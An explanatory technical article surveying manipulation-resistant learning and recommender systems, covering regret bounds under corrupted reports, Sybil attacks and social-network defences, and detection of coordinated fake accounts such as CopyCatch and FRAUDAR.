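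Chornomaz and colleagues showed that, up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable excess error (the error beyond that of the best rule) is of order √(dβ). For a single merchant and β = 0.1%, this is about 3%. Their method picks one of M strategies, each with probability proportional to e^(−t × loss), where loss is the strategy's average loss over the records. This resembles the multiplicative weights method. With a large t, the system nearly always picks the best strategy, but a few altered records can change which one that is. A smaller t makes the choice more stable but less accurate. Setting t = √(ln M / β) balances instability and inaccuracy, making both of order √(β ln M).

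When a class has infinitely many rules, the system first draws a small random sample and uses it to choose a finite set of rules that represents the whole class. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no altered records.

The simple sampling method loses this protection if the attacker knows the system's random numbers, because the attacker can then work out which 1,000 records the system will use and rewrite all of them. Chornomaz and colleagues give a construction that avoids this problem. The system computes the probability q that the randomised method would answer "late", draws one random number r between 0 and 1, and answers "late" if r is at most q. Even an attacker who knows r can shift q only slightly, so the answer changes only when r happens to be close to q. The attacker can't arrange for r to be close to q, because in this model the population of cases is fixed before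 the system draws r.

No learner, randomised or not, can do much better than √(dβ). With a single merchant and β = 0.1%, a good learner must go from almost always predicting "on time" to almost always predicting "late" as the merchant's late rate rises from about 47% to 53%. The attacker can rewrite records to make the true rate look up to 0.1 percentage points higher or lower, a window of 0.2 points. About 32 such windows cover the range, so in at least one of them the chance of predicting "late" must change by about 3 points. If the merchant's late rate is in that window, the attacker gains an advantage of the same order.

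The constants in these results are far apart. The proven upper bound is 36√(dβ) × ln(e/(dβ)), and the lower bound is √(dβ)/36. The upper bound falls below 1 only if dβ is less than about four in a million. More data doesn't remove the excess error, though. Chornomaz and colleagues showed that for any learner, there is a fixed population of cases in which an attacker can force an error of order √(dβ) at infinitely many sample sizes.

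## Does knowing who is connected to whom reduce the interactions needed?

Knowing who is connected to whom can greatly reduce the number of interactions a system needs, but mainly when manipulators hold a large share of the accounts. If they hold only 1%, Christiano's bound for users in a social network is weaker than his bound without one. Network information is still useful because anyone who can open accounts for free can raise the manipulator share β at will.

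### Free accounts

Suppose the marketplace starts with 990,000 honest users and 10,000 manipulators, and the manipulators open another 980,000 accounts, raising β from 1% to 50%. If the new accounts report as often as everyone else, the group bound rises from about 0.45 to about 6.3 per honest user over 20 purchases. Most of the robust estimators described earlier stop working at 50%. At $3 a month for each phone-verified account, the price in the Community Notes study, this attack would cost just under $3 million a month. If accounts are free, manipulators can raise β at no cost, so no bound that depends on β protects anybody.

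Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), showed how hard it is to prevent this without a trusted authority. In his model, computers know one another only through messages. Two accounts can prove that they belong to different parties only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Such tests have several weaknesses:

- An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can run 1,000 accounts, because the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest participant.
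- If newcomers take the test at different times, one attacker can take it again and again and open any number of accounts.
- If q existing accounts can vouch for a new one, q colluding accounts can admit as many others as they like.
- If honest participants don't coordinate when they test newcomers, one weak attacker can get a different account past each set of q vouchers. With 990,000 honest participants and q = 100, that makes 9,900 accounts.

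A system that tolerates a fraction φ of bad accounts therefore tolerates only a fraction φ/g of bad participants, where g is the number of accounts each one can run. If the marketplace tolerates β = 1% bad accounts and each manipulator can run 100 accounts, it tolerates about 100 manipulators per million people.

The marketplace has a central operator, who could demand identity documents. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could completely eliminate Sybil attacks, but notes that in practice someone has to check each person manually or face to face. The certifying authority also has to detect and cancel stolen identities. Christiano suggests charging an entry fee and redistributing the money so that additional manipulators do honest users no net harm, but leaves the design as an open problem.

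### Counting links instead of accounts

A system that knows who is connected to whom can exploit the fact that links to honest people are harder to get than accounts. According to the introduction to Yu's survey in *Distributed Computing Column 43*, someone who creates many identities will still struggle to get many honest users to befriend them all.

Christiano's graph bound assumes that every account has D links, mainly to keep the formula simple. Let A be the number of attack links, which connect an honest user to a manipulator. Without the network, the regret of the honest group H is of order √(T(βN + ln M)). With it, the bound becomes

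$$\sqrt{T\left(\frac{A}{D}+\frac{N\ln D}{D}+\ln M\right)}$$

For a large marketplace, ln M is negligible, and the average per user is about √(k(c + (ln D)/D)), where c = A/(ND) is the probability that a random link, followed from a random end, leads from an honest user to a manipulator. If people formed links at random, c would be close to β. But if each of the 10,000 manipulators has 200 links, of which only two lead to honest users, c is 0.01%, a hundredth of β.

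Additional fake accounts don't increase A unless they gain honest friends, but they do increase N, which counts every account. With D = 200, each fake account adds about 0.026 to the sum inside the brackets, compared with 1 without the network. Using the network therefore makes free accounts much less damaging, but an unlimited number of them still makes the bound useless.

### A table of who belongs together

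Without the network, Christiano's algorithm learns separately for each account how much weight to give its reports. With the network, it learns about all the accounts together. Like the accept-or-decline algorithm, it keeps a table of probabilities for pairs of accounts, but it uses a separate table for each strategy. Each table gives the probabilities that both accounts in a pair belong to H, that only one does, and that neither does.

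A table of this kind can contain contradictions. For example, three accounts can't all be in different groups if there are only two, but a table could still give each pair a 100% probability of being in different groups. To limit this, the algorithm requires the table to be positive semidefinite, meaning that its entries could be the correlations of some set of random numbers. In the example, this condition caps the probability at 75% for each pair. The true maximum is 67%, so the condition still allows some impossible tables, but a computer can check it efficiently.

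Before each decision, the algorithm chooses the table with the lowest sum of past losses and a penalty. The penalty prevents a few reports from changing the table too much. Christiano uses the negative log-determinant, which is lowest for tables that leave group membership as uncertain as possible. (The log-determinant measures the entropy, or spread, of normally distributed random numbers with the given correlations.)

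To use the network, Christiano subtracts from the penalty an amount that grows with the probability that linked accounts belong to the same group. Reports from one account then affect how the algorithm treats its neighbours. If an account keeps reporting high losses for a strategy that works well for others, the algorithm gives less weight to reports about that strategy from the account and its neighbours.

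### Protection from the first purchase

Christiano says that the graph bound is already meaningful when each user makes a single decision. With D = 200, few attack links and all constants taken as 1, an honest user's expected regret on a first purchase is at most about 0.16. But at β = 1%, the bound without the network is only 0.1. The graph bound is higher because its (ln D)/D term is 0.026, which already exceeds β. Users would need about 650 links each before the network improved the bound.

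The picture changes when there are many fake accounts. The next table gives the number of decisions per user needed to bring the regret down to 0.1 per decision, if D = 200, attack links are negligible and fake accounts report as often as honest ones:

| Fake accounts per honest user | Without the network | With the network, constants taken as 1 | With the network, constants from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
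| 0.01 | 1 | 3 | 87 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 3 | 104 |
| 1 | 200 | 11 | 343 |
| 10 | 11,000 | 320 | 10,400 |

The last column includes only the constants that the two bounds don't share. With these, the network helps slightly, and only in the bottom row. With all the constants in the proofs, the graph bound exceeds the largest possible loss until each user has made about ten decisions, even when there are hardly any fake accounts.

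Most of this comes from one loose inequality with a constant of 16. Solving for the maximum exactly shows that a constant of 1 is enough, which brings the bound for a first purchase to about 0.87, where 1 is the worst possible loss. So the claim about a single decision is technically right, but the proven protection is very weak.

A better proof could not remove the second term completely. Suppose the network consists of closed circles of D people, and only one person in each circle ever buys anything. The links then give no information about how the active users relate to each other, so the system has to learn about N/D strangers. Christiano concludes that a term of order 1/D is unavoidable, but knows of no reason why the factor ln D would be necessary.

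Knowing the network also does little to protect individual users. Across 20 purchases, the graph bound gives no guarantee for groups of fewer than about 36,000 users, compared with 200,000 without the network. This calculation again sets constants to 1 and assumes that the group has few links to outsiders.

The largest improvement is in accept-or-decline decisions. With 200 links per user and almost no attack links, Christiano's algorithm reaches a regret of 0.1 after about 26 decisions per user instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. This is below the earlier minimum of 100, which came from groups picked in hindsight, whose members have many links to outsiders. The network has to include both sides of each transaction, so the algorithm suits a site where users trade with one another. Christiano leaves open how to use the network efficiently when users choose between several merchants under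 partial feedback.

### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

Security researchers had earlier used social links to decide which accounts to admit. In *SybilGuard* (2006), Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues proposed a method for systems with no central operator. It relies on random walks, which move from account to account along randomly chosen links. A walk that starts at an honest user seldom reaches fake accounts, because few links connect honest users to them. Sufficiently long walks from two honest users are likely to meet, so a user accepts an unknown account if its walk intersects their own.

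With n honest users, SybilGuard admits on the order of √n × ln n fake accounts per attack link. For a million honest users, this is about 14,000 per link, ignoring constants, so 100 attack links could let in more fake accounts than there are honest users.

*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) reduced this by a factor of order √n, to about ln n fake accounts per attack link. In the paper's experiments with a million accounts, the reduction was about 200-fold. By the formula, 100 attack links let in about 1,400 fake accounts, or 0.14% of all accounts, which is low enough for the ordinary bounds in β to be useful again. With 10,000 attack links, about 138,000 fake accounts get in, or 12%.

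Both guarantees assume that the honest part of the network is fast mixing, which means that a random walk of about ln n steps for n users (14 for a million) is nearly equally likely to end almost anywhere. Yu and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that nobody had confirmed this for real social networks when they designed SybilGuard. Later measurements showed that many networks mix more slowly than the methods assume.

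Slow mixing is a problem because these methods in effect pick out the close-knit community around a trusted account. Suppose 90,000 of the marketplace's honest customers live on an island and have few friends elsewhere. To a customer on the mainland, the island looks much like a cluster of fake accounts. As with the rural customers earlier, a test that accepts the islanders also accepts manipulators with as many links to the mainland. Manipulators can also choose where to place their links, and a few links close to the trusted account help them more than the same number elsewhere.

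The guarantees also assume that fake accounts obtain few links to honest users and that the network stays fixed. On some real social networks, fake accounts obtain many such links. Manipulators can also keep rearranging the links among their own accounts, which can greatly increase their gains against SybilLimit over time.

Christiano's graph bound doesn't need fast mixing. It holds however the links are arranged, as long as every user has the same number, so the islanders can count as part of H. But his algorithm never excludes an account, so it doesn't cap the number of fake accounts as SybilLimit does.

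### Learning only from neighbours

The methods so far use links as evidence about accounts. In other systems, links determine whose recommendations a user receives. The earlier blocking algorithm for bandits was designed for settings where any user could ask any other for a recommendation, and its regret grew with m, the total number of manipulators. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2022) studies the case where users can ask only their neighbours.

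The old blocking rule can fail badly here, because honest users sometimes block one another after early mistakes. Such blocking hardly matters if everyone can talk to everyone, since each user can hear about the best option directly. But if n honest users stand in a line and share one malicious neighbour, that neighbour can time its bad recommendations so that the honest users keep blocking each other, and word of the best option stops passing along the line. The last user may not hear of it until about e^(e^(n/3)) rounds have passed, which is about 5 × 10²³ rounds for 12 users.

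The remedy is a more cautious rule. A user blocks a neighbour only if the recommended option did badly and the user's own favourite hasn't changed recently. Users who are still changing their minds are in no position to judge other people's advice. With this rule, the regret of user i over k rounds is of order

$$\left(\frac{S}{n}+d_i\right)\frac{\ln k}{g}$$

plus a term that doesn't grow with k. Here S is the number of options, g is the gap between the best two, and $d_i$ is the number of manipulators among the user's own neighbours. In the long run, then, distant manipulators do no harm. The result requires that honest users form a connected network even without the manipulators and, as before, that each option has the same success rate for everyone.

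In the marketplace with 1,000 merchants, the leading factor in the new bound is about 2 for a user with two manipulators among their neighbours. The factor is 1,000 under the old bound or for a user learning alone.

But this doesn't help a customer who makes 20 purchases. The term that doesn't grow with k is a polynomial in S, n, m and 1/g, and it covers the time the best option takes to spread. Even if it were only proportional to the number of users, it would be about a million rounds.

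Vial and colleagues also ran simulations on random networks. When each pair of users had a 50% chance of being linked, the old rule could do worse than no blocking, and at 25% it could do worse than learning alone. The new rule had lower regret than the algorithm without blocking at every density they tested.

### Random contacts

If any participant can contact any other, the system can choose new contacts for each participant at random every round. This prevents manipulators from surrounding a particular victim, as they can in a fixed network. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) uses this idea to train models on many computers without a central server.

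In each round, every computer does the following:

1. It improves its copy of the model using its own data.
2. It requests the current models of s randomly chosen computers.
3. It combines them with its own, using a form of averaging that a minority of false models can't move far.

Each computer requests models instead of accepting whatever others send, because manipulators could otherwise send false models to everyone in every round.

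The averaging works only if fewer than half of the s + 1 models are false. El Mrini and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this holds for every honest computer in every round even if s grows only with the logarithm of the number of computers. The guarantee applies to each participant individually, but it covers only whom they meet, not how well their model works.

With 100,000 computers, 10% of them malicious, and 200 rounds, the formula requires about 680 contacts per round for 99% confidence. In El Mrini and colleagues' simulations, 30 were enough. A direct calculation is consistent with this, giving about a 93% chance that no honest computer ever meets a malicious majority. They also note that methods for fixed networks would need each honest computer to have at least 20,001 neighbours.

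That simulation counted contacts without training any models, because training so many would have taken too much computation. The training runs used at most 100 computers. In one, 20 computers, 3 of them malicious, learned to classify small photographs. With 6 random contacts per round, they reached close to 75% accuracy, about the same as when each contacted all 19 others. The worst-performing honest computer did consistently better with random contacts than in fixed networks that used the same amount of communication.

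If honest computers have different kinds of data, longer training does not remove an error roughly proportional to the malicious share of their contacts. Choosing contacts at random also offers no protection when accounts are free, because each fake account is as likely to be chosen as an honest one. If the manipulators in the large simulation added 12,500 accounts to their 10,000, their share would rise from 10% to 20%. With 30 contacts per round, honest computers would then meet a malicious majority about 900 times during the same training.

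## Can the system tell coordinated manipulators from honest users?

A system can identify manipulators from their behaviour only if doing harm requires them to act differently from honest users. This is true of many manipulators. For example, someone who sells fake reviews usually has many customers and few accounts, so the same accounts repeatedly appear together in reviews of different products. But no test of behaviour can detect manipulators who can do harm while behaving exactly like some honest group.

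### Two explanations for the same reports

Suppose 10,000 customers report that a merchant is excellent and another 10,000 report that it is terrible. The merchant may have paid for the praise, or a rival may have paid for the complaints. If the reports would be the same either way, a test based only on the reports can't distinguish the two cases. If it flags the praise 90% of the time when it is paid for, it also flags those 10,000 people 90% of the time when they are honest. Qiao's impostors, with their invented purchase histories, exploit the same fact. The system needs evidence from outside the reports, such as a payment record.

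When manipulators behave slightly differently from honest users, a test can do better than guessing, up to a limit. Let V be the total variation distance between the two kinds of behaviour. The probability that the test accuses an honest account plus the probability that it misses a manipulator can be as low as 1 − V, but no lower (restated in *Inhomogeneous Submatrix Detection*, 2026).

Suppose honest accounts report 50% of a merchant's orders as late and manipulators report 60%. With 20 reports per account, the share of honest users wrongly flagged and the share of manipulators missed add up to at least 0.66 under any test. The best test flags every account that reports 12 or more late orders, which catches 60% of manipulators but also flags 25% of honest users. The minimum total falls to about 0.3 with 100 reports per account and about 0.001 with 1,000. Manipulators can respond by lying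 less. If they report 51.4% of orders as late, they are as hard to detect with 1,000 reports each as they were at 60% with 20.

Identifying the manipulators takes more evidence than detecting that some exist. *Active Hypothesis Testing for Correlated Combinatorial Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives the classical requirement for identifying an anomalous set: enough evidence to distinguish it from the set most easily confused with it. For a group of 100 manipulators, that other set might be 99 of them plus one innocent account that behaves similarly. The amount of data needed for a completely correct list therefore depends on the least conspicuous manipulator.

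### How evidence of coordination adds up

Coordinated accounts may look normal one at a time and still resemble each other too much. Arias-Castro, Bubeck and Lugosi (2012), in *Detecting positive correlations in a multivariate sample*, worked out when such a resemblance is detectable. In marketplace terms, N accounts all review the same k merchants. The honest accounts' scores are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Somewhere among them, s accounts follow a shared script, so that the scores of any two have a correlation of ρ. Each of their scores is a mixture:

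$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\rho}\times\text{script} + \sqrt{1-\rho}\times\text{own noise}$$

If the operator already suspects a particular group, the test is simple. For each merchant, add up the group's scores and square the total, then sum the squares over all merchants. Independent scores partly cancel out, while scripted ones reinforce each other. On average, a scripted group exceeds the value expected from honest accounts by

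$$(s-1)\,\rho\,\sqrt{k/2}$$

standard deviations. With ρ = 0.05 and 20 reviews each, ten accounts reach only 1.4 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A hundred accounts reach 16. Ten accounts would need about 2,400 reviews each to provide the same evidence, because it grows in proportion to the number of accounts but only with the square root of the number of reviews.

An operator who doesn't suspect anyone in particular has to search. There are about 10^442 ways to choose 100 accounts from a million, and some of those groups will look coordinated by chance. For the real group to stand out, its correlation must be at least of order

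$$\max\left\{\frac{\ln(N/s)}{k},\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/s)}{s\,k}}\right\}$$

For a million accounts, with constants taken as 1, this gives:

| Coordinated accounts, s | 20 reviews each | 100 reviews each | 1,000 reviews each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.092 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.069 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.046 | 0.005 |

In a search for a coordinated group, the number of reviews per account matters more than the number of accounts. When every account has 20 reviews, a group of 10,000 is only 2.5 times easier to find than a group of ten, because a larger group provides more evidence but is also one of many more possible groups. Increasing the reviews per account from 20 to 100 lowers the smallest detectable correlation by a factor of five in every row.

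The evidence against the hundred accounts with ρ = 0.05 is overwhelming once a tip-off identifies them, but a blind search at 20 reviews would miss them. Arias-Castro and colleagues proved that for groups well below √N, or 1,000 accounts here, no test can do much better than the formula. For larger groups, a test on the sum of everyone's scores can be more sensitive, but it requires knowing what honest users would report about each merchant on average, which is what the marketplace is trying to learn.

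When the number of reports per account, k, is far below ln N (about 14 for a million accounts), no test, including the search, can reliably detect a group much smaller than √N unless its members' reports are almost identical. A marketplace of that size with 20 purchases per user is barely above this threshold. *Detection of correlations* (2011) studied the case of a single report per account, and Arias-Castro and colleagues later found that a few reports are hardly better than one.

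No computer can check 10^442 groups either. Arias-Castro and colleagues conjecture that every near-optimal test is too slow in some cases, because the problem resembles finding a large clique hidden in a random graph. Comparing accounts in pairs is feasible, but its guarantee requires a correlation of at least √(5 ln N / k), which is 0.83 with 100 reviews and 0.26 with 1,000.

### Comparing users with their own cluster

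These calculations treat honest users as independent, but real users share tastes. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) model shared tastes in *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization* by assigning every user to one of several clusters. All members of a cluster have identical preferences, expressed as weights on an item's features. Corrupted users behave like members of a cluster most of the time but occasionally report false rewards. The system gets partial feedback and doesn't know the clusters or which users are corrupted.

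The method works like this:

1. The system starts with a graph in which every user has a link to every other.
2. After each round, it updates its estimate of the active user's preferences. It then cuts that user's links to anyone whose estimated preferences are too different.
3. Users who are still connected, directly or through others, count as one cluster. The system pools their reports to choose recommendations.
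4. For each user, the system also keeps an ordinary estimate, in which every report counts equally. It flags the user if this is too far from the robust estimate for the user's cluster.

The robust estimates give less weight to a user's reports on the kinds of item where the system is still unsure about that user's taste. A false report would otherwise do the most damage there, because little other data contradicts it. The ordinary estimate does not reduce the weight of these reports, so false ones pull it away from the cluster.

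Wang and colleagues proved that, once the system has had enough rounds to learn the clusters, any user it flags is corrupted with high probability. The theorem doesn't limit how many corrupted users the system misses, so a detector that never flagged anyone would also satisfy it. With 1,000 users, 50 features and 95% confidence, the formula requires more than 8 billion rounds even with favourable values for the unknown quantities, but the experiments lasted only one million.

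Those experiments measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted user looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Data | Users | Corrupted | AUC after 200,000 rounds | AUC after 1 million rounds | Final rounds per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 10% | 0.599 | 0.855 | 1,000 |
| Movielens (films) | 1,000 | 10% | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1,000 |
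| Amazon (products) | 1,400 | 3.5% | 0.639 | 0.840 | 710 |
| Yelp (restaurants) | 2,000 | 30.9% | 0.452 | 0.628 | 500 |

A simpler detector that compared only robust estimates scored close to 0.5 on all four datasets. Comparing ordinary with robust estimates therefore does improve detection, but it requires hundreds of interactions per user. After 200 rounds per user, classification of the synthetic users was only slightly better than guessing.

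All the corrupted behaviour was simulated. The researchers labelled Amazon users as corrupted if fewer than 20% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", and the Yelp data already had labels. These labels only determined which simulated users would lie. Those users reversed their rewards during the first 20,000 rounds, or about 10 to 20 rounds each, and were honest afterwards. They weren't trying to promote anything, and they didn't adapt to the detector.

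A more careful group could exploit the method's definition of corruption by having every member consistently report the same invented taste. The manipulators would match one another and form their own cluster, so the method would not flag them. They would also do little harm there, because the system doesn't pool their reports with anyone else's. To affect honest users, they would have to join an honest cluster and then report different tastes from its members, which the method is designed to detect.

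### Lockstep behaviour

Selling Likes on Facebook creates a pattern. A user can Like a Page only once, so a seller needs many accounts for every customer. Since Facebook makes accounts hard to fake or steal, sellers reuse the ones they have. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that Facebook used to find this lockstep behaviour, defined as a group of accounts that all Like the same set of Pages, with the Likes for any one Page falling within the same short period. The group and the set must each reach a minimum size. The period can differ from Page to Page, so a seller can't escape detection by waiting a month between customers.

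The search starts from randomly chosen Likes. For each Like, the system finds other accounts that Liked the same Page at about the same time, looks for other Pages those accounts have in common, and repeats the process with those Pages. It also accepts near matches, where each account Likes most but not all of the Pages. In 2013 it was running on a graph of over a billion users.

How much can an attacker still do? Beutel and colleagues analysed a greedy attacker who takes one Page at a time and adds as many Likes as possible without completing a lockstep group. All F fake accounts can Like the first b − 1 Pages. From then on, each Page can have only a − 1 Likes at once. For P Pages, the total is

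$$(b-1)F + (a-1)(P-b+1)$$

In an example with a = 20 accounts, b = 5 Pages and a period of one week (Facebook kept the real values secret), an attacker with 1,000 accounts and 100 customers could add 5,824 Likes at once, out of a possible 100,000. After that, each Page could gain fewer than 20 Likes a week. The attacker could still deliver all 1,000 Likes to every Page in about a year.

Attackers can do much better than the greedy attack. If each account Likes each Page at random with a probability of 0.3, the attack produces about 30,000 Likes, and the chance that any 20 accounts have five Pages in common is only about 0.1%. If the system also catches accounts that match on four Pages out of five, the attacker can lower the probability to 0.16 and still add about 16,000 Likes. The largest number of Likes that avoids detection is unknown, because finding it is a version of the Zarankiewicz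 problem, open since 1951. Beutel and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers will struggle to find an optimal strategy, but attackers can still add thousands of Likes at random with little risk of detection.

### Hiding among normal activity

A fake account can look more normal by also reviewing popular merchants that haven't paid for anything. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed a detector that this kind of camouflage can't fool. It looks for a block of accounts and merchants with an unusually high density, which in its simplest form is

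$$\text{density}=\frac{\text{reviews between accounts and merchants in the block}}{\text{number of accounts}+\text{number of merchants}}$$

The formula doesn't count reviews of merchants outside the block, so adding them can't lower the block's density. The same is true for hijacked accounts, whose camouflage is the real owner's past activity.

The algorithm starts with every account and merchant and repeatedly removes the one that contributes least to the total number of remaining reviews, until none are left. It then returns the densest block it found along the way. Hooi and colleagues proved that this block is at least half as dense as the densest one in the graph.

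This limits how much fraud can stay hidden. Let h be the density of the densest block of purely honest reviews. If a fraudulent block has a density above 2h, the block the algorithm returns has a density above h, so it must include some fake reviews. A group of s accounts working for c merchants can therefore be sure of hiding only if it writes at most 2h(s + c) fake reviews. If h = 10, the limit for 1,000 accounts and 100 merchants is 22,000 reviews out of a possible 100,000.

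In the marketplace with 20 purchases per user, this guarantee may never apply. No account can write more than 20 reviews, so the density of any block is below 20. If some honest block has a density of 10, fraudsters can't reach twice that. Hooi and colleagues tighten the limit by assuming that paying merchants want fake reviews to make up a sizeable share of their total. (A merchant can't easily add camouflage, since that would require more reviews from honest customers.)

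In a 2009 Twitter graph with 1.47 billion links, FRAUDAR found a block of 4,031 by 4,313 accounts in which 68% of the possible links existed. Most of the accounts had posted tweets showing that they used follower-buying services, compared with almost none in two control groups. Twitter had not caught them in seven years. The tweets are good evidence that the block was fraudulent, but they don't show how much fraud FRAUDAR missed.

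Fraudsters can also spread their activity thinly across many accounts. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) cites a campaign on the Chinese network Weibo in which 3 million fake accounts followed just 20 customers. Even if every account followed all 20, the density by the formula above would be just under 20. The paper lists FRAUDAR among the methods that this kind of attack can weaken. However, the attack needs so many accounts that it is practical only where they are very cheap.

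Density methods are still in use. *Dupin* (2025), developed with Grab, a payment and food delivery company in Southeast Asia, searches for dense groups of transactions that suggest coupon or rebate abuse. Such methods don't depend on the text of a review, which Hooi and colleagues considered too easy to imitate. Language models make the text even easier to imitate, but a fake review still adds a link between an account and a merchant.

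### Honest users who look coordinated

Lockstep behaviour rules out coincidence but not an innocent common cause. If a food newsletter recommends five merchants, and 20 of its readers buy from all five and review them within the week, those readers exactly meet the definition in Facebook's example. The correlation test has the same problem. If a hundred readers' reviews have a correlation of 0.05 because the readers all trust the same critic, the test gives 16 standard deviations, the same as for a hundred paid accounts with that correlation.

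The detector can also mistake honest users with rare tastes for manipulators. In Wang and colleagues' model, members of a cluster have identical preferences, and the threshold for flagging a user falls as data accumulates. An honest user who differs slightly from the rest of their cluster will eventually be flagged as they interact more, unless the system first moves them to another cluster. With hijacked accounts, by contrast, the detector may be right about the fake reviews, but the operator may still punish the wrong person.

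When manipulators are rare, many of the users flagged by even a very accurate detector are honest. Suppose a detector catches 99% of manipulators and wrongly flags only 1% of honest users. In the marketplace with a million accounts and β = 1%, it flags 9,900 manipulators and 9,900 honest users, so half of the flags are wrong.

The detectors described here are not nearly that good. The next table uses the best AUC from Wang and colleagues' experiments, 0.855, and assumes that suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width for both kinds of user:

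| Honest users flagged | Manipulators caught | Honest people accused | Manipulators accused | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 99,000 | 5,900 | 94% |
| 1% | 20% | 9,900 | 2,000 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 990 | 550 | 64% |
| 0.01% | 1.3% | 99 | 130 | 43% |

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. Flagging only the accounts that fail two independent tests, each 99% accurate, would catch about 9,800 manipulators and wrongly flag only 99 honest people. But tests of behaviour often make the same errors. For example, the newsletter's readers would probably fail both a lockstep test and a density test. The tweets about follower-buying services were a more useful check on FRAUDAR because they were a different kind of evidence.

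Whether accusing users does more good than harm depends on what happens to the people accused. Suppose the marketplace uses the 1% setting in the table and excludes everyone it flags. This lowers β from 1% to about 0.8%, and Christiano's group bound over 20 purchases falls from about 0.45 to 0.40 per honest user. Across the remaining honest users, the bound improves by the equivalent of about 44,000 completely failed purchases, or 4.4 for each of the 9,900 people wrongly excluded. If exclusion harms an honest person more than four or five such failures would, the improvement in the bound can't justify it. The actual harm from manipulators may be well below the bound, in which case even a milder penalty could be too much.

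## Can harm be limited without identifying the manipulators?

A system can limit harm without deciding who is a manipulator. It can require accounts to earn their influence, calculate how many false reports a result could withstand without changing, or withhold an answer that is too uncertain. These methods still burden honest users, and each burdens different people.

### Influence that accounts have to earn

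Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), describe a method they call the influence limiter. It borrows an idea from prediction markets, where traders gain or lose according to how much each trade improves the shared forecast. The method keeps separate records for each person who receives recommendations. For a customer called Alice, it works like this:

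1. Other accounts rate an item one after another. After each rating, the system updates its prediction of whether Alice will like the item.
2. If Alice later rates the item herself, the system calculates how much each account's rating reduced or increased the error of the prediction.
3. It adds any improvement to that account's allowance and subtracts any damage.
4. On the next item, it limits how far the account can move the prediction, so that the worst possible damage is no more than the allowance.

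Each account starts with an allowance of c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the system has to withstand and c is the total damage the operator will accept. The harm an account does can never exceed the good it has already done by more than c/n, so n fake accounts can do at most c of net damage in total.

Take c = 1 and n = 100, and measure damage by squared error. A simple way to enforce the limit is to let an account move the prediction by a fraction of the distance equal to its allowance. Suppose the prediction for every item starts at 0.5, the account's rating would move it to 0.9 if there were no limit, and Alice likes every item:

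| Rating | Allowance before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.010 | 0.504 |
| 5th | 0.038 | 0.515 |
| 10th | 0.196 | 0.578 |
| 13th | 0.487 | 0.695 |
| 16th | 1.058 | 0.900 |

After 15 useful ratings the account has full influence. If it now praises an item that Alice dislikes, the squared error rises by 0.56 and the allowance falls to about 0.50, so its next lie moves the prediction only half as far. Its lies can do at most 1.058 of damage in total, and its useful ratings had already done 1.048 of good. Manipulators can still build up a good record before they start lying, but they must first give enough useful ratings to gain the influence that their lies use up. The bound holds for Alice individually and doesn't depend on what share of the accounts are honest.

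However, it covers only immediate damage. A rating that does no harm by itself may still cause the recommender to misread later ratings. Resnick and Sami think this is a bigger danger in recommenders than in markets, because an attacker can often predict how a well-known algorithm will respond.

### The information that protection wastes

Honest accounts also start with almost no influence, so the system largely ignores their first ratings. In the example, a perfectly reliable reviewer needs 15 ratings to gain full influence. If the system has to withstand 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100, the reviewer needs 29, and every further hundredfold increase in fake accounts adds about 14.

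In *The influence limiter*, Resnick and Sami (2007) proved that the information lost from each honest rater is at most of order log(n/c). In *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (2008), they proved that any equally robust method must lose this much in the worst case.

The proof uses fake accounts that rate at random. An account whose ratings are decided by coin toss has a 1 in 8,192 chance of being right 13 times in a row, so among 10,000 such accounts there is probably at least one with a perfect record. The system can't distinguish that account from a well-informed reviewer with the same record, so to limit the account's influence it must also disregard most of the reviewer's ratings. An attacker with unlimited accounts can match any record by chance, so a system that withstands every such attack must discard everything that honest raters report.

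In the marketplace, an account can earn credit with Alice only on items that she has rated too. She makes 20 purchases, so no account can collect 29 useful ratings before she has finished. With n = 10,000, a reviewer who was right about her first 19 purchases could move the prediction for the last one only about 6% of the way. Honest reviewers therefore have little influence, and Alice gets less accurate predictions. The operator could treat a group of customers who receive identical recommendations as one person. This would provide more feedback, but the guarantee would then cover the group and not each member.

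*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) proposes *MagMell*, a design for ranking scientific publications that scores each account by the lowest of several signals. An account with signals of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 scores 0.3, and gains nothing by inflating the first two. In simulations on synthetic data, networks of fake accounts and collusion rings lost rank once they went beyond a small scale. But the ranking of honest accounts also reflected their quality less accurately, because one weak signal is enough to hold back a good author. Nobody has yet built the full system.

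### Giving trust only when it is needed

*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2009) comes from some of the researchers behind SybilGuard and SybilLimit. They wanted a defence that didn't depend on the number of fake accounts staying small, because even a few can do damage when most honest users don't vote. If 0.1% of a million honest users vote on an item, 1,000 fake accounts can cast as many votes.

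In DSybil's model, every item is either good or bad for Alice, and in each round she wants one good item, such as a news story worth reading. The system adjusts its trust in other accounts according to how she liked the items they voted for. But no account gains trust in a round where the accounts she already trusts are giving her enough help. Otherwise, fake accounts could build trust just by voting for items that everyone knows are good. Under this rule, honest accounts that vote for those items don't gain trust either.

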